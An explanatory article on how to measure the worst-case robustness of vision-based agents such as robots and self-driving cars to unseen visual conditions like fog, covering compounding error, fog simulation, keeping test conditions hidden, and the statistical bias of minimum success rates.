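# Worst-case robustness of vision-based AI agents to unseen visual conditions, and how to judge it

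## What worst-case robustness means for an agent that acts on what it sees

A vision-based agent repeatedly takes in images and chooses actions that change what it sees next. Self-driving cars, camera-guided drones and many robot arms are examples. These agents learn much of their behaviour from data, and they can fail when fog, a dirty lens or something else changes the images in a way the data did not include. Worst-case robustness is how well an agent performs under the most damaging of these changes. An agent can perform well on average across many conditions and still fail almost completely in one of them.

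*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple task that illustrates the problem. A simulated agent has five seconds to reach a grey object in a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and moving shadows. At each step it receives one greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels, seen from its own position, and outputs three numbers that set how far it moves forward or back, how far it moves sideways, and how much it turns. The simulator then moves the agent and returns the next image. The agent gains 20 points for reaching the object and loses one for every step without reaching it, so over many trials it learns to head straight there. Suppose its developers train it only in clear air, and a tester then adds fog. The object and the route to it are unchanged, but the images no longer resemble the ones the agent learned from. The organisers of a competition built on this task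 warn on its website, *Mouse vs AI*, that a modest shift in the images can ruin performance that was close to perfect in training.

An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into an action. The training distribution is the mix of images and situations the agent saw in training, and anything unlike that mix is out-of-distribution. A perturbation is a change in what the agent sees, such as fog, that leaves the task and its correct solution the same. Moving the target is not a perturbation, because it changes the correct solution. A corruption is a perturbation that degrades the image itself, such as noise, blur or an artificial fog layer. Severity is the strength of a perturbation on a stated scale. The success rate is the share of trials in which the agent completes the task under the stated rule, which here is contact with the target within five seconds.

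A held-out condition is a perturbation that testers use but keep from the agent and its developers during training. Whether a condition is held out depends on who has had access to it, not on how the image looks. Schneider and colleagues gave entrants in their competition a foggy version of the landscape to train in, so fog is not held out there. They kept three other perturbations secret, and those are held out.

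### Why an agent differs from an image classifier

Much of the research on visual robustness concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a single picture. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical benchmark, which applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to a fixed set of pictures and counts the correct labels. A wrong label on one picture does not affect the next picture.

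An agent's mistakes affect what it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) describes the problem this creates for policies that learn by copying a demonstrator. The policy's own actions determine the inputs it is tested on, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same source. Suppose the foraging agent mistakes a shrub for the target in fog. It walks to the shrub, and now leaves fill its view, with the target somewhere behind them. Training may never have included such a view, and another mistake is more likely from there. Researchers call this compounding error. Fog therefore shifts the agent's inputs both by changing how each place looks and by causing mistakes that change which places the agent visits. Agents that learn by trial and error, as in the foraging task, do experience the consequences of their own mistakes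 during training, but training in clear air exposes them only to the mistakes they make in clear air.

An agent can also move to get a better view, whereas a classifier has to work from a single photograph. If the agent is unsure about a grey shape in fog, it can step closer, and at half the distance the shape looks about twice as large with half as much fog in between. How much this helps depends on how often the agent looks. Many robot policies predict a short sequence of movements and carry out part of it, sometimes for as long as a second, before they take in a new image. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this limits a robot's ability to correct itself. When they gave their policies a long enough memory of past images, the best performers were those that took in new images most often.

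A short calculation shows both effects. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions in a trial and misreads the image at each one independently with probability $\varepsilon$. If every misreading causes the trial to fail, the trial succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{50}$. If the agent recovers from nine in ten misreadings, the probability of success is $(1-0.1\varepsilon)^{50}$.

| Chance of misreading one image | Success if every misreading is fatal | Success if the agent recovers from nine in ten |
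|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 61% | 95% |
| 5% | 8% | 78% |

Suppose the agent misreads 0.1% of images in clear air and 1% in fog. A classifier's accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 99%, which hardly anyone would notice, but the success rate of the agent that cannot recover from a mistake would fall from 95% to 61%.

The independence assumption is almost certainly false in fog, because consecutive images from the same spot look alike and misreadings therefore cluster. For the same overall $\varepsilon$, clustering leaves more trials with no misreading at all, so the table's figures for fatal misreadings are too low. However, a mistake that takes the agent into unfamiliar surroundings raises $\varepsilon$ for later steps, so the figures with recovery are too high. The table shows how the quantities relate and does not predict how a real agent will perform.

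Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a mistake in the situations the demonstrator visits, and $T$ the number of steps. The expected number of mistakes in an episode can then be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$, because a mistake can occur at any of $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. For 50 steps and a 1% error the ceiling is 25 mistakes. A classifier labelling 50 unconnected pictures would average half a mistake. (An agent that went wrong at every step after its first error would average about 11, so the ceiling is loose in this instance.)

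The ceiling on the extra cost grows linearly with the number of steps $T$ if two conditions hold. First, the error rate $\varepsilon$ must hold in the situations the agent itself reaches. Second, a single mistake must add at most a fixed cost $u$, which is the case when the demonstrator could take over and get back on course within a few steps. The ceiling is then $uT\varepsilon$, or 1.5 for $u=3$. To meet the first condition, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the demonstrator for the right action in the situations that result, and add those examples to the training data.

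In theory, compounding error can be worse when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives an example in which the lower bound on the error grows by a factor of 17/16 with each added step until it reaches a ceiling. In practice, the error is often milder. Zeng and colleagues studied what determines how long a robot should act before looking again. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, making the demonstrations independent of the demonstrator's memory mattered much more than remedies for compounding error. Compounding error was present in their tests but was not the main factor, so a robot's failure late in a long task is weak evidence of it.

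Recovery usually takes extra time. *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026) tested a robotic bronchoscope, a camera on a flexible tube that an agent steers through the airways, with glycerol on the lens. The agent still reached four of five targets, but it needed about 419 control actions on average, compared with 270 with a clean lens. Five runs are too few to support a success rate, but the increase in actions is large. In *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for agents that navigate by camera, agents that succeed on corrupted images also typically take longer and less efficient paths. These runs count as successes under a generous time limit, but some would be failures under a tight one, like the five seconds of the foraging task. A success rate in fog therefore means little unless the reader knows the time limit.

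### Three meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" most commonly means the worst of a finite list of tested conditions. A tester chooses the perturbations, measures the success rate under each, and reports the lowest as the minimum success rate (MSR), often beside the mean over all conditions, the average success rate (ASR). The MSR depends on the list as much as on the agent, because adding a condition can lower the minimum but never raise it. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on ten simulated handling tasks. VLAs are robot policies that take images and a written instruction and output movements. Partway through each run, the researchers introduced either fog or one of four kinds of blur. Fog cut the success rate of one model, SmolVLA, from 71.5% to 46.0%,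 but Gaussian blur cut it to 25.0%. The other model, GR00T N1.7, dropped only from 81.5% to 78.0% in fog, but fell to 40.0% under glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass. A tester with only fog on the list would have reported GR00T's worst case as 78%.

"Worst case" can also mean the worst setting within a range. Fog varies in density, and a lamp varies in position and brightness, so a test at a few fixed values may miss the most harmful one. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) described a light source in a simulated robot scene by four numbers (two for position, one each for radius and intensity) and used a search program to look for harmful combinations. The program tries ten settings in each of 50 rounds and draws each new batch around the most harmful settings found so far. The model OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of trials in the unaltered scene, 38% with random lighting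 and 63% with lighting found by the search. A stronger model, π0.5, failed in 4% of trials in the unaltered scene, 5% with random lighting and 12% after the search.

Liu and colleagues found a far bigger gap when they rotated the objects, with π0.5 failing in 35% of trials under random rotations and 86% under rotations chosen by the search. But a cup on its side has to be grasped differently, so that result goes beyond perturbation as the term is used here. The failure rate from any such search is a lower bound on the worst case, since a longer search might find something worse.

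In security research, worst-case robustness usually means robustness to the worst input an adversary could construct. Ford and colleagues give exact definitions that distinguish this from a classifier's robustness to random corruption. Let $E$ be the set of all images that the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to a corruption is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image lies outside $E$. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies further than a small distance $\delta$ from the nearest point of $E$, so that no change smaller than $\delta$ can cause an error. A classifier can do well by the first measure and badly by the second. In one of their worked examples, a linear classifier errs on only 1% of noisy versions of a small colour image, where the noise typically moves the image a distance of 5.54. The nearest error must then be about 0.23 away, more than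 twenty times closer. Random noise would almost never hit that error, but an adversary can aim for it.

These meanings are only partly related. If a range includes every condition on a list, the agent's success rate at the worst setting in the range cannot be higher than its lowest success rate on the list, so the list gives an optimistic figure. Success against an adversary restricted to tiny changes has no such relation to the other two measures, because thick fog alters an image far more than the adversary is allowed to, and the adversary can make changes that no weather produces.

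Experiments on classifiers support this. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the most harmful small changes they can find, improved a classifier's performance against such changes and on the corruption benchmark as a whole. But the classifier did worse in fog, and under the most severe loss of contrast it scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary classifier. Later findings on the overall effect conflict. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that the usual form of adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, while *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports gains in every broad family of them. Both report losses for fog and contrast. Because these results come from classifiers, they are a reason to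 run separate tests on agents but don't measure the effect on them.

To judge how badly an agent can fail in conditions it has not encountered, we look at the worst listed condition and the worst setting within a stated range, because weather and wear are not chosen to exploit the agent's weak points. Below, "worst case" means one of these two unless an adversary is named.

### What 80% in fog tells a reader

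Suppose a developer reports that an agent succeeds in 80% of trials in fog. A reader cannot tell whether that is good without a reference point, meaning a score or standard to compare it with. Several such reference points are available.

How to interpret an 80% success rate in fog depends partly on the agent's own score in clear conditions. If that was 82%, fog made little difference; if it was 100%, fog caused every failure. Retention, which is the success rate under the perturbation divided by the success rate in clear conditions, is 98% for the first agent and 80% for the second. The clear score alone doesn't show how well an agent will do in fog, however. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot policies with impressive success rates on standard tasks and found them consistently brittle once camera position, lighting or other features of the scene changed.

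Another candidate is the failure rate that the application permits. A score of 80% means 200 failures in a thousand trials, which is too many for an operator who can accept only one, however well the agent did in clear air. A third candidate is the best score possible from the same images. If fog hides the target in a fifth of the trials, 80% may be close to that limit, apart from lucky guesses.

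The remaining candidates for comparison are animals and people. Mice performed Schneider and colleagues' foraging task in the same virtual landscape, and the organisers invite entrants to beat their performance. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026), the winning team reports a final score of 95.4%, which raises the same question as the 80% figure. For a car, the obvious comparison is a person driving the same road in the same fog.

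## Choosing the perturbations and keeping them unseen

The list of conditions used to measure an agent's minimum success rate should start with those it will meet in use. A delivery robot, for example, will meet fog, low sun, a smeared lens and a poor video link. For years the standard list came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five severity levels to the test pictures of ImageNet, a large photo collection. They cover noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) added changes that depend on the layout of the scene, such as shadows from a new lamp or a lens focused at the wrong distance.

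The list should cover several families of corruption, because robustness to one corruption is weak evidence of robustness to another. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tested classifiers trained with augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images so that the model learns to cope with the changes. The strongest combination of methods cut the error under one type of patterned noise from 79% to 48%, but under a corruption called inverse sparkles only from 77% to 74%.

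Near-duplicate perturbations use up trials and add little. Kar and colleagues checked for them by correlating the errors that different corruptions caused in the same model. The average correlation was 0.28 among their own corruptions and 0.32 among those from ImageNet-C, so neither list had much redundancy. A tester can run the same check on an agent with a few pilot trials.

### How thick to make the fog

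Fog affects an image in two ways. The droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, and they scatter light from the surroundings into it. The standard model, which Kar and colleagues use, gives the brightness of each pixel as

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I$ is the pixel's brightness in fog, $J$ is its brightness in clear air, and $d$ is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. $A$ is the airlight, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The attenuation coefficient $\beta$, measured per metre, is larger for thicker fog. Subtracting $A$ from both sides gives $I - A = (J - A)e^{-\beta d}$, so the difference in brightness between an object and the fog behind it is multiplied by $e^{-\beta d}$, which is the share of the contrast that remains.

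Most people describe fog by its visibility $V$, the distance at which an object is barely distinguishable. If 2% of the contrast remains at that distance, then $e^{-\beta V} = 0.02$ and $\beta = 3.912/V$. A visibility of 50 m gives $\beta = 0.078$ per metre. The table below applies this to a dark object with a brightness of 50, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in fog with a brightness of 200.

| Distance | Contrast left (2% convention) | Brightness of the object (fog = 200) | Contrast left (5% convention) |
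|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 46% | 131 | 55% |
| 20 m | 21% | 169 | 30% |
| 40 m | 4% | 193 | 9% |
| 50 m | 2% | 197 | 5% |

The last column is there because 2% is not the only convention. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, an entry by the international body for marine navigation aids, gives 5% as the agreed threshold for practical observation and 2% for ideal conditions. Automatic weather stations also measure the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which adds fog to street photographs, uses the 5% threshold too, with the formula $\beta = 2.996/V$. A tester who puts a weather station's visibility into the 2% formula makes the fog about 31% too dense. A test report should therefore give either $\beta$ or the visibility together with the convention.

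Even $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the distances in the task. In the foraging task the target starts about 0.77 m away, and at that distance fog with a visibility of 50 m leaves 94% of the contrast. The same fog leaves 21% at 20 m on a road. To reduce contrast that much in the foraging task, the visibility would have to be 1.9 m. The two tasks can be compared fairly using the product $\beta d$, where $d$ is the distance at which the agent has to make its decision.

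The model is also limited because it assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the airlight is the same across the image, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* describes as generally valid only by day. At night, each street lamp and headlight lights up the fog around it. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in driving videos, handles this by adding up the scattered light from every lamp. Testing how a car performs in fog at night requires a model of that kind.

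The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a random, cloud-like texture with the diamond-square algorithm and lay it over the photograph, so a pedestrian at 10 m and a house at 100 m are treated alike. This may be good enough for a classifier looking at one picture, but it removes the contrast an agent would gain by moving closer. In the example above, advancing from 20 m to 10 m more than doubles the contrast, from 21% to 46%, but with an overlaid texture the agent gains only a larger image of the object. The texture also causes a problem in video. If the program draws a new texture for every image, the fog flickers, and an agent with a memory could average some of it away. If the program keeps one texture throughout, the fog moves with the camera, like dirt on the lens.

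ImageNet-C's severity levels run from barely visible to severe, but a "3" for fog and a "3" for blur have no common unit. Kar and colleagues matched their corruptions to ImageNet-C's using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, so that at each level both sets had the same average similarity to the clean images. This makes the levels comparable as images, but not in how much they harm an agent. Fog that hides one small, distant target may hardly change the rest of the picture.

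*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark for classifiers, sets severity by performance instead. The highest level of each corruption reduces either people or a standard classifier to guessing. This guarantees a full range of difficulty, but the scale depends on the people and classifier used to set it. A physical scale is better for fog, since another tester can reproduce it and an operator can compare it with local weather records. For a car, a tester might use visibilities of 200, 100, 50 and 25 m and report the success rate at each.

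### Where the fog enters the pipeline, and when

A simulated perturbation should enter the imaging process where its real counterpart would. Light crosses the air, passes through the lens and reaches the sensor, and software then compresses and shrinks the image before the policy receives it. Suppose a sensor adds random noise of about five brightness levels. In real fog, it adds this noise to a scene the fog has already faded. If a tester instead adds fog to a photograph that already contains the noise, then at 20 m the fog formula fades the noise too, to about one level, and the faint object is easier to pick out than it should be. *SynFog* (2024), a set of simulated foggy driving scenes, avoids this by computing the foggy light first and then passing it through a simulated camera.

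Image size and file format also affect the result. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of their work, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that tests on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. A tester should therefore corrupt the image at the camera's full resolution and then shrink it exactly as the agent's software does. ImageNet-C comes as lightly compressed files, so every corrupted image also has slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues instead applied their corruptions in memory, and they warn that this choice can change results, especially for fine-grained noise.

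A tester can produce the fog with an image filter, in a 3D simulator or in a physical chamber.

| Method | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the camera image | Poor for painted fog, better if the filter uses distances | Exact and repeatable | Low |
| Change in a 3D simulator | Fog thickens with distance and responds to the agent's movements, but the whole scene is artificial | Exact, and the same trial can run with and without fog | A simulator of the task, plus rendering time |
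| Fog chamber | Real droplets and a real camera | Density varies and needs measuring | Space, equipment and staff time for every trial |

Filters that use distance take little more time to apply than uniform ones. On one graphics processor, Kar and colleagues needed 0.87 seconds to apply a distance-dependent focus blur to 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for a uniform blur. A program can estimate the distances from a single photograph. A model's errors on images made with estimated distances correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images made with true distances. Filters also work on physical robots. Lee and colleagues digitally added fog to a robot's camera stream in their tests, but they physically switched off the lights.

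If an agent already runs in a simulator, it makes sense to add the fog there. Schneider and colleagues built all the perturbations for the foraging task this way. But good performance in simulated fog may not carry over to a real street.

Chambers avoid that doubt but are harder to control. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) describes a small acrylic box in which light travels 114 mm through fog from a theatrical fog machine. The researchers did not calibrate the camera or the fog's brightness, so they do not estimate $\beta$. The fog in the box would need a visibility of about 28 cm to reduce contrast as much as 20 m of the road fog above does. Testing a moving agent takes a chamber the size of a building.

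A small chamber is still useful for checking a filter. The tester photographs scenes in real fog, applies the fog filter to clear photographs of the same scenes, and compares the agent's errors on the two sets. Kar and colleagues did something similar for focus blur, using commercial effects software instead of real photographs, and found a correlation of 0.80, but they did not run that check on their simulated fog.

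The tester must also decide when the fog begins. If it is there from the first image, the agent never sees the scene clearly. If it arrives partway through, as in the robot tests by Lee and colleagues, an agent with a memory may already know where the target is. Late onset is also usually easier because less of the task remains. If an agent finishes before the fog arrives, its success should not count as a success in fog. A fixed starting time also favours fast agents, since they have done more of the task by then. Starting the fog at a fixed point in the task, such as halfway to the target, removes this advantage.

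### Checking that the task can still be solved

An agent may fail in thick fog because it is weak or because the images no longer contain the information it needs, and only the first kind of failure counts against it. The top severity level of a benchmark can cause the second kind. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of methods for steering image models, leaves out ImageNet-C's level 5 because the corruption often hides the object the model has to recognise.

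Simple arithmetic can rule out some settings. In the example with a visibility of 50 m, the dark object differs from the fog by $150\,e^{-\beta d}$ brightness levels. Beyond about 73 m the difference is less than half a level, so in a noise-free image with whole-number brightness values the object and the fog become identical, and no policy could find the object in that image. The task may still be solvable if the agent has time to move closer, so the check has to cover the whole trial, including its time limit.

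Li and colleagues offer a more general way to check whether a condition is solvable. They trained a large classifier further on about 336,000 pictures with the same corruptions as their test. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures cut into bent vertical lines, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other images. Such high scores prove that the pictures still contained the information needed to classify them, so the earlier failures were the classifier's own. Where other images covered parts of the object like stickers, accuracy rose only from 24.6% to 67.4%. This lower score does not prove that the condition is unsolvable, because the remaining third may be impossible or may need a better model or more training.

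For an agent, the equivalent is a specialist, a copy trained in the test fog at the test severity until it stops improving. If the specialist reaches 95% and the agent under test reaches 40%, most of the gap is due to the agent. If the specialist reaches only 45%, the tester has no good evidence that a higher score was possible and should report the condition separately or reduce the severity. The specialist is used only as a check and is not ranked.

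A specialist can also succeed for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues suspect that theirs relied on cues that people would not use. In a simulator, a programming mistake might leave the target's shadow free of fog, and the specialist would learn to look for the shadow. Running the specialist with the target made invisible would expose this. A run with blank images would also show how many trials an agent can win without seeing anything.

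People are a natural alternative to a specialist, since a condition they can handle must be solvable. But when people fail, the pictures may still contain the necessary information. Li and colleagues showed 19 people each picture for 2.5 seconds, and the best classifier far outperformed the best person on the sticker pictures.

### How a hidden condition stops being unseen

Even if fog is kept out of the training environment, the agent may still have trained on something similar. Mintun and colleagues showed this for motion blur by training classifiers with various augmentations, none of which included blur, and testing them on blurred pictures. Augmentations that shifted or rotated the image helped a great deal, while those that altered colours did not. This happened because the training program overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like motion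 blur.

To measure such resemblances, they defined a distance between a set of augmentations $\mathbb{A}$ and a corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

Here $f$ is the average change that an alteration causes in the internal features of a trained network, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses only the closest augmentation because even rare examples are enough for a network to learn from. When the researchers mixed impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) into the training images, the error on this noise stayed low until the share of images with it was almost zero. Across 512 sets of augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

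They then built a new set of corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C but are as hard for an ordinary classifier. Adding patches of noise to the training images had cut the error on ImageNet-C by 8.8 percentage points, but it cut the error on the new set by only 1.1 points. The best combination of methods cut the error by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 points on the new set, so some of its robustness was general.

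Fog is especially easy to leak in this way. If $d$ is the same for every pixel, the fog formula only lowers the contrast and shifts the brightness, as two of the most common augmentations do. The distance measure is unreliable here, since it did not predict the error in fog for one popular augmentation method.

Mintun and colleagues propose splitting the perturbations into a development set and a final test set that bear little resemblance to each other. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already supplied four extra corruptions for development, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the test set. To see how much contrast and brightness augmentation contributed to an agent's score in fog, a tester can also ask for a second agent trained without it and compare the two scores. A developer who expects fog should train for it, but the resulting score then measures preparation for fog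 and is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle unexpected conditions.

Pretraining is harder to control because many agents use an image model that has already learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures, some of which show fog. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They also measured FID, a distance between sets of images based on a neural network's features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark.

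Li and colleagues therefore invented corruptions too strange to appear on the web, such as the mosaics and bent lines. These are new to the models but less relevant, because robots will not encounter them on real streets. Their novelty is also temporary, because Li and colleagues have published the pictures and can only ask others not to train on them. A tester who cares about fog should keep the realistic fog and add an agent trained from scratch on fog-free images for comparison, since a pretrained agent may already have seen fog. In the foraging competition, for example, Mouse vs AI's *Submission Guide* allows entrants to use any augmentation, public dataset or pretrained model, so a perturbation that the organisers keep secret may still be familiar to an entrant's agent.

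Repeated scoring also weakens secrecy. Suppose a team submits 20 agents that would each succeed in 70% of trials in the long run, and the organisers test each one on 100 trials. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 78%. The team can also use its scores to improve later agents. If training in a darker landscape raises its score, the team has learned something about a hidden condition and can build the next agent accordingly. The team learns even more if the organisers report a separate score for each condition instead of a single total.

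Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed this problem in *The Ladder* for competitions in which entrants submit lists of predicted labels. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the published scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Their method updates a team's published score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the possible error by 10 on an ordinary leaderboard, but the limit on error that their method guarantees grows by a factor of only about 1.4. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the method may still be vulnerable to a team with many accounts. Simpler measures are a limit on submissions and a private test set for the final ranking, which the foraging competition also uses.

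Blum and Hardt's guarantees assume that the test examples are a random sample from one source, and they limit only how far a team can overfit to that sample. They don't protect against a team working out that one hidden condition is darkness and preparing for it, because that team will also do well on a fresh sample of dark trials. The final test therefore needs new kinds of perturbation as well as new trials. It also helps to leave the hidden conditions undescribed, as Schneider and colleagues deliberately did.

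### What a claim of novelty must specify

"Tested in unseen fog" can mean several things, so developers who make this claim should report four facts. They should give the exact condition, including its severity, because an agent trained in fog with 200 m visibility may never have seen fog with 50 m visibility. They should say whether the condition was absent from pretraining, from training on the task, or from both. They should also name the closest condition the agent did train on, including augmentations. Finally, they should say how many times they saw a score on the test condition before the final test.

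A usable claim about a foraging agent might be: "The agent had no fog in its task training, but the training program varied contrast at random. Its image model learned from web photographs, some of them foggy. We saw four scores in fog before the final test." This agent can apply what it learned about fog to a new task, but its score is weak evidence about conditions unlike any in its training. The same result would be stronger evidence if the agent had been trained from scratch in clear air, without contrast augmentation, and nobody had seen its fog scores before the final test. An equivalent record for a mouse or a human driver would have to include what they had seen before the experiment.

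## Scoring the worst case and stating its uncertainty

After choosing the conditions, a tester runs a number of trials in each and reduces the results to a few figures. Let $k$ be the number of conditions and $\hat p_c$ the success rate observed in condition $c$. The average and minimum success rates are then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\hat p_c \qquad\qquad \text{MSR} = \min_{c}\,\hat p_c$$

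Schneider and colleagues rank the entrants in their foraging competition by $(\text{ASR}+\text{MSR})/2$. The two invented agents below have the same average, but agent B fails in most of the noisy trials.

| | Clear | Fog | Darkness | Blur | Noise | ASR | MSR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 88% | 85% | 84% | 83% | 86% | 83% | 84.5% |
| Agent B | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 40% | 86% | 40% | 63% |

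With five conditions, an extra point in the worst one adds 0.6 to the combined score, and an extra point in any other adds 0.1. Developers who want to rank higher therefore have reason to focus on the weakest condition, even if performance in the others drops somewhat. A reader who sees only the combined score can't tell how weak that condition is. A score of 80% could come from an agent that succeeds in 80% of trials in every condition, or from one with an average of 90% and a minimum of 70%.

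The comparison also depends on whether the average includes the clear condition, and Schneider and colleagues describe the average both ways. Without the clear condition, agent A averages 85% and agent B 82.8%, so the agents are no longer tied.

Research on classifiers calls the same minimum worst-group accuracy. The usual reason for using it, given in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), is that an average weighted by how often each group occurs can stay high while rare groups do badly. If noise affected agent B during 2% of its working hours, its average success in use would be about 96%. That figure is correct and useful to an operator, but it doesn't show that the agent mostly fails in noise.

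### Alternatives to the minimum

| Measure | Calculation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention in the worst condition | MSR ÷ clear score | 92% | 40% |
| Absolute drop | clear score − MSR | 7 points | 59 points |
| Mean of the worst two conditions | average of the two lowest scores | 83.5% | 68% |

Retention and absolute drop both compare an agent with itself, so an agent that performs poorly everywhere can still score well on them. An agent that reaches the target in 50% of clear trials and 49% of trials in its worst condition has a retention of 98% and a drop of one percentage point. It beats agent A on both measures, although A does far better in every condition. The absolute drop can also understate a serious change. A fall in success rate from 99.9% to 99% is less than one point, but it means ten times as many failures.

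The mean of the worst two conditions is an example of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction of outcomes. If the fraction covers a single condition, the measure equals the MSR, and if it covers all of them, the measure equals the ASR. The mean of the worst two uses more trials than the MSR, so chance affects it less. But it can hide one disastrous condition among several mild ones, as agent B's 68% does.

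Averaging scores over severity levels can hide a change in the ranking. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test of twelve policies for humanoid robots, the policy that led under mild changes to the scene, lighting and camera did not keep its lead at every higher severity level. A buyer could not rely on an averaged score to choose a policy for harsh conditions.

Robust optimisation turns the minimum into a rule for choosing an agent. Its minimax objective is to find the policy $\pi$ whose worst result is as good as possible:

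$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{c}\;p_c(\pi)$$

Here $p_c(\pi)$ is the policy's true success rate in condition $c$. The rule ranks agent A above agent B, which seems right. But it also ranks an agent that succeeds in 84% of trials in every condition above one that succeeds in 99% in four conditions and 83% in the fifth, and few operators would agree with that. If one condition is close to impossible, every agent has the same poor minimum and the rule can't separate them. This is another reason to check that each condition is solvable before including it.

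None of these summaries replaces the full table of scores. With five conditions there is no good reason to leave the table out.

### Why the lowest observed score is usually too low

An observed success rate depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent's true rate is 95% in each of five conditions, and a tester runs 100 trials in each. Most of the scores will fall within about two points of 95%. If the tester reports the lowest score, it will tend to be below 95% even though the agent performs equally well in all five conditions.

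The size of this bias can be calculated exactly. Let $X$ be the number of successes in $n$ trials in one condition. The lowest of $k$ independent counts reaches $j$ only if all of them do, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MSR}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(X \ge j)^{k}$$

If an agent's true success rate is 95% in each of five conditions, and each condition is tested with 100 trials, the expected lowest score is 92.4%. The lowest score falls below 95% in 91% of such tests and is 90% or lower in 13% of them. With 500 trials per condition, the expected lowest score rises to 93.8%.

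| Conditions | Trials in each | Expected lowest score if every true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 100 | 92.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 90.6% |
| 20 | 25 | 85.6% |

The second and last rows both use 500 trials in total, but spreading those trials over more conditions makes the same agent look almost seven points worse. Two MSRs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of conditions and trials. Schneider and colleagues give 100 trials per condition in one part of their paper and 500 in another. For an agent like this one, that difference shifts the expected minimum by about 1.4 points.

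The bias has the same direction even when the true rates differ. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), which deals with fairness between groups of workers, derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expected values. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated a classifier's accuracy on 5,000 people divided into five to 150 groups. Every measure of group differences they tried, including the gap between the best and worst groups, overstated the true value, and the error grew with the number of groups. The bias almost disappears, however, when one condition is much worse than the rest. Agent B's lowest score will come from the noise condition in almost every test, so its expected MSR is very close to the true 40%.

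The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, doesn't automatically fix the problem. It draws new samples from the observed trials and recalculates the summary each time, but the observed scores already contain random variation, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues studied this effect for the variance between groups. When the groups truly had equal accuracy, none of their ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance. They derived a correction for the variance, but it does not apply to a minimum.

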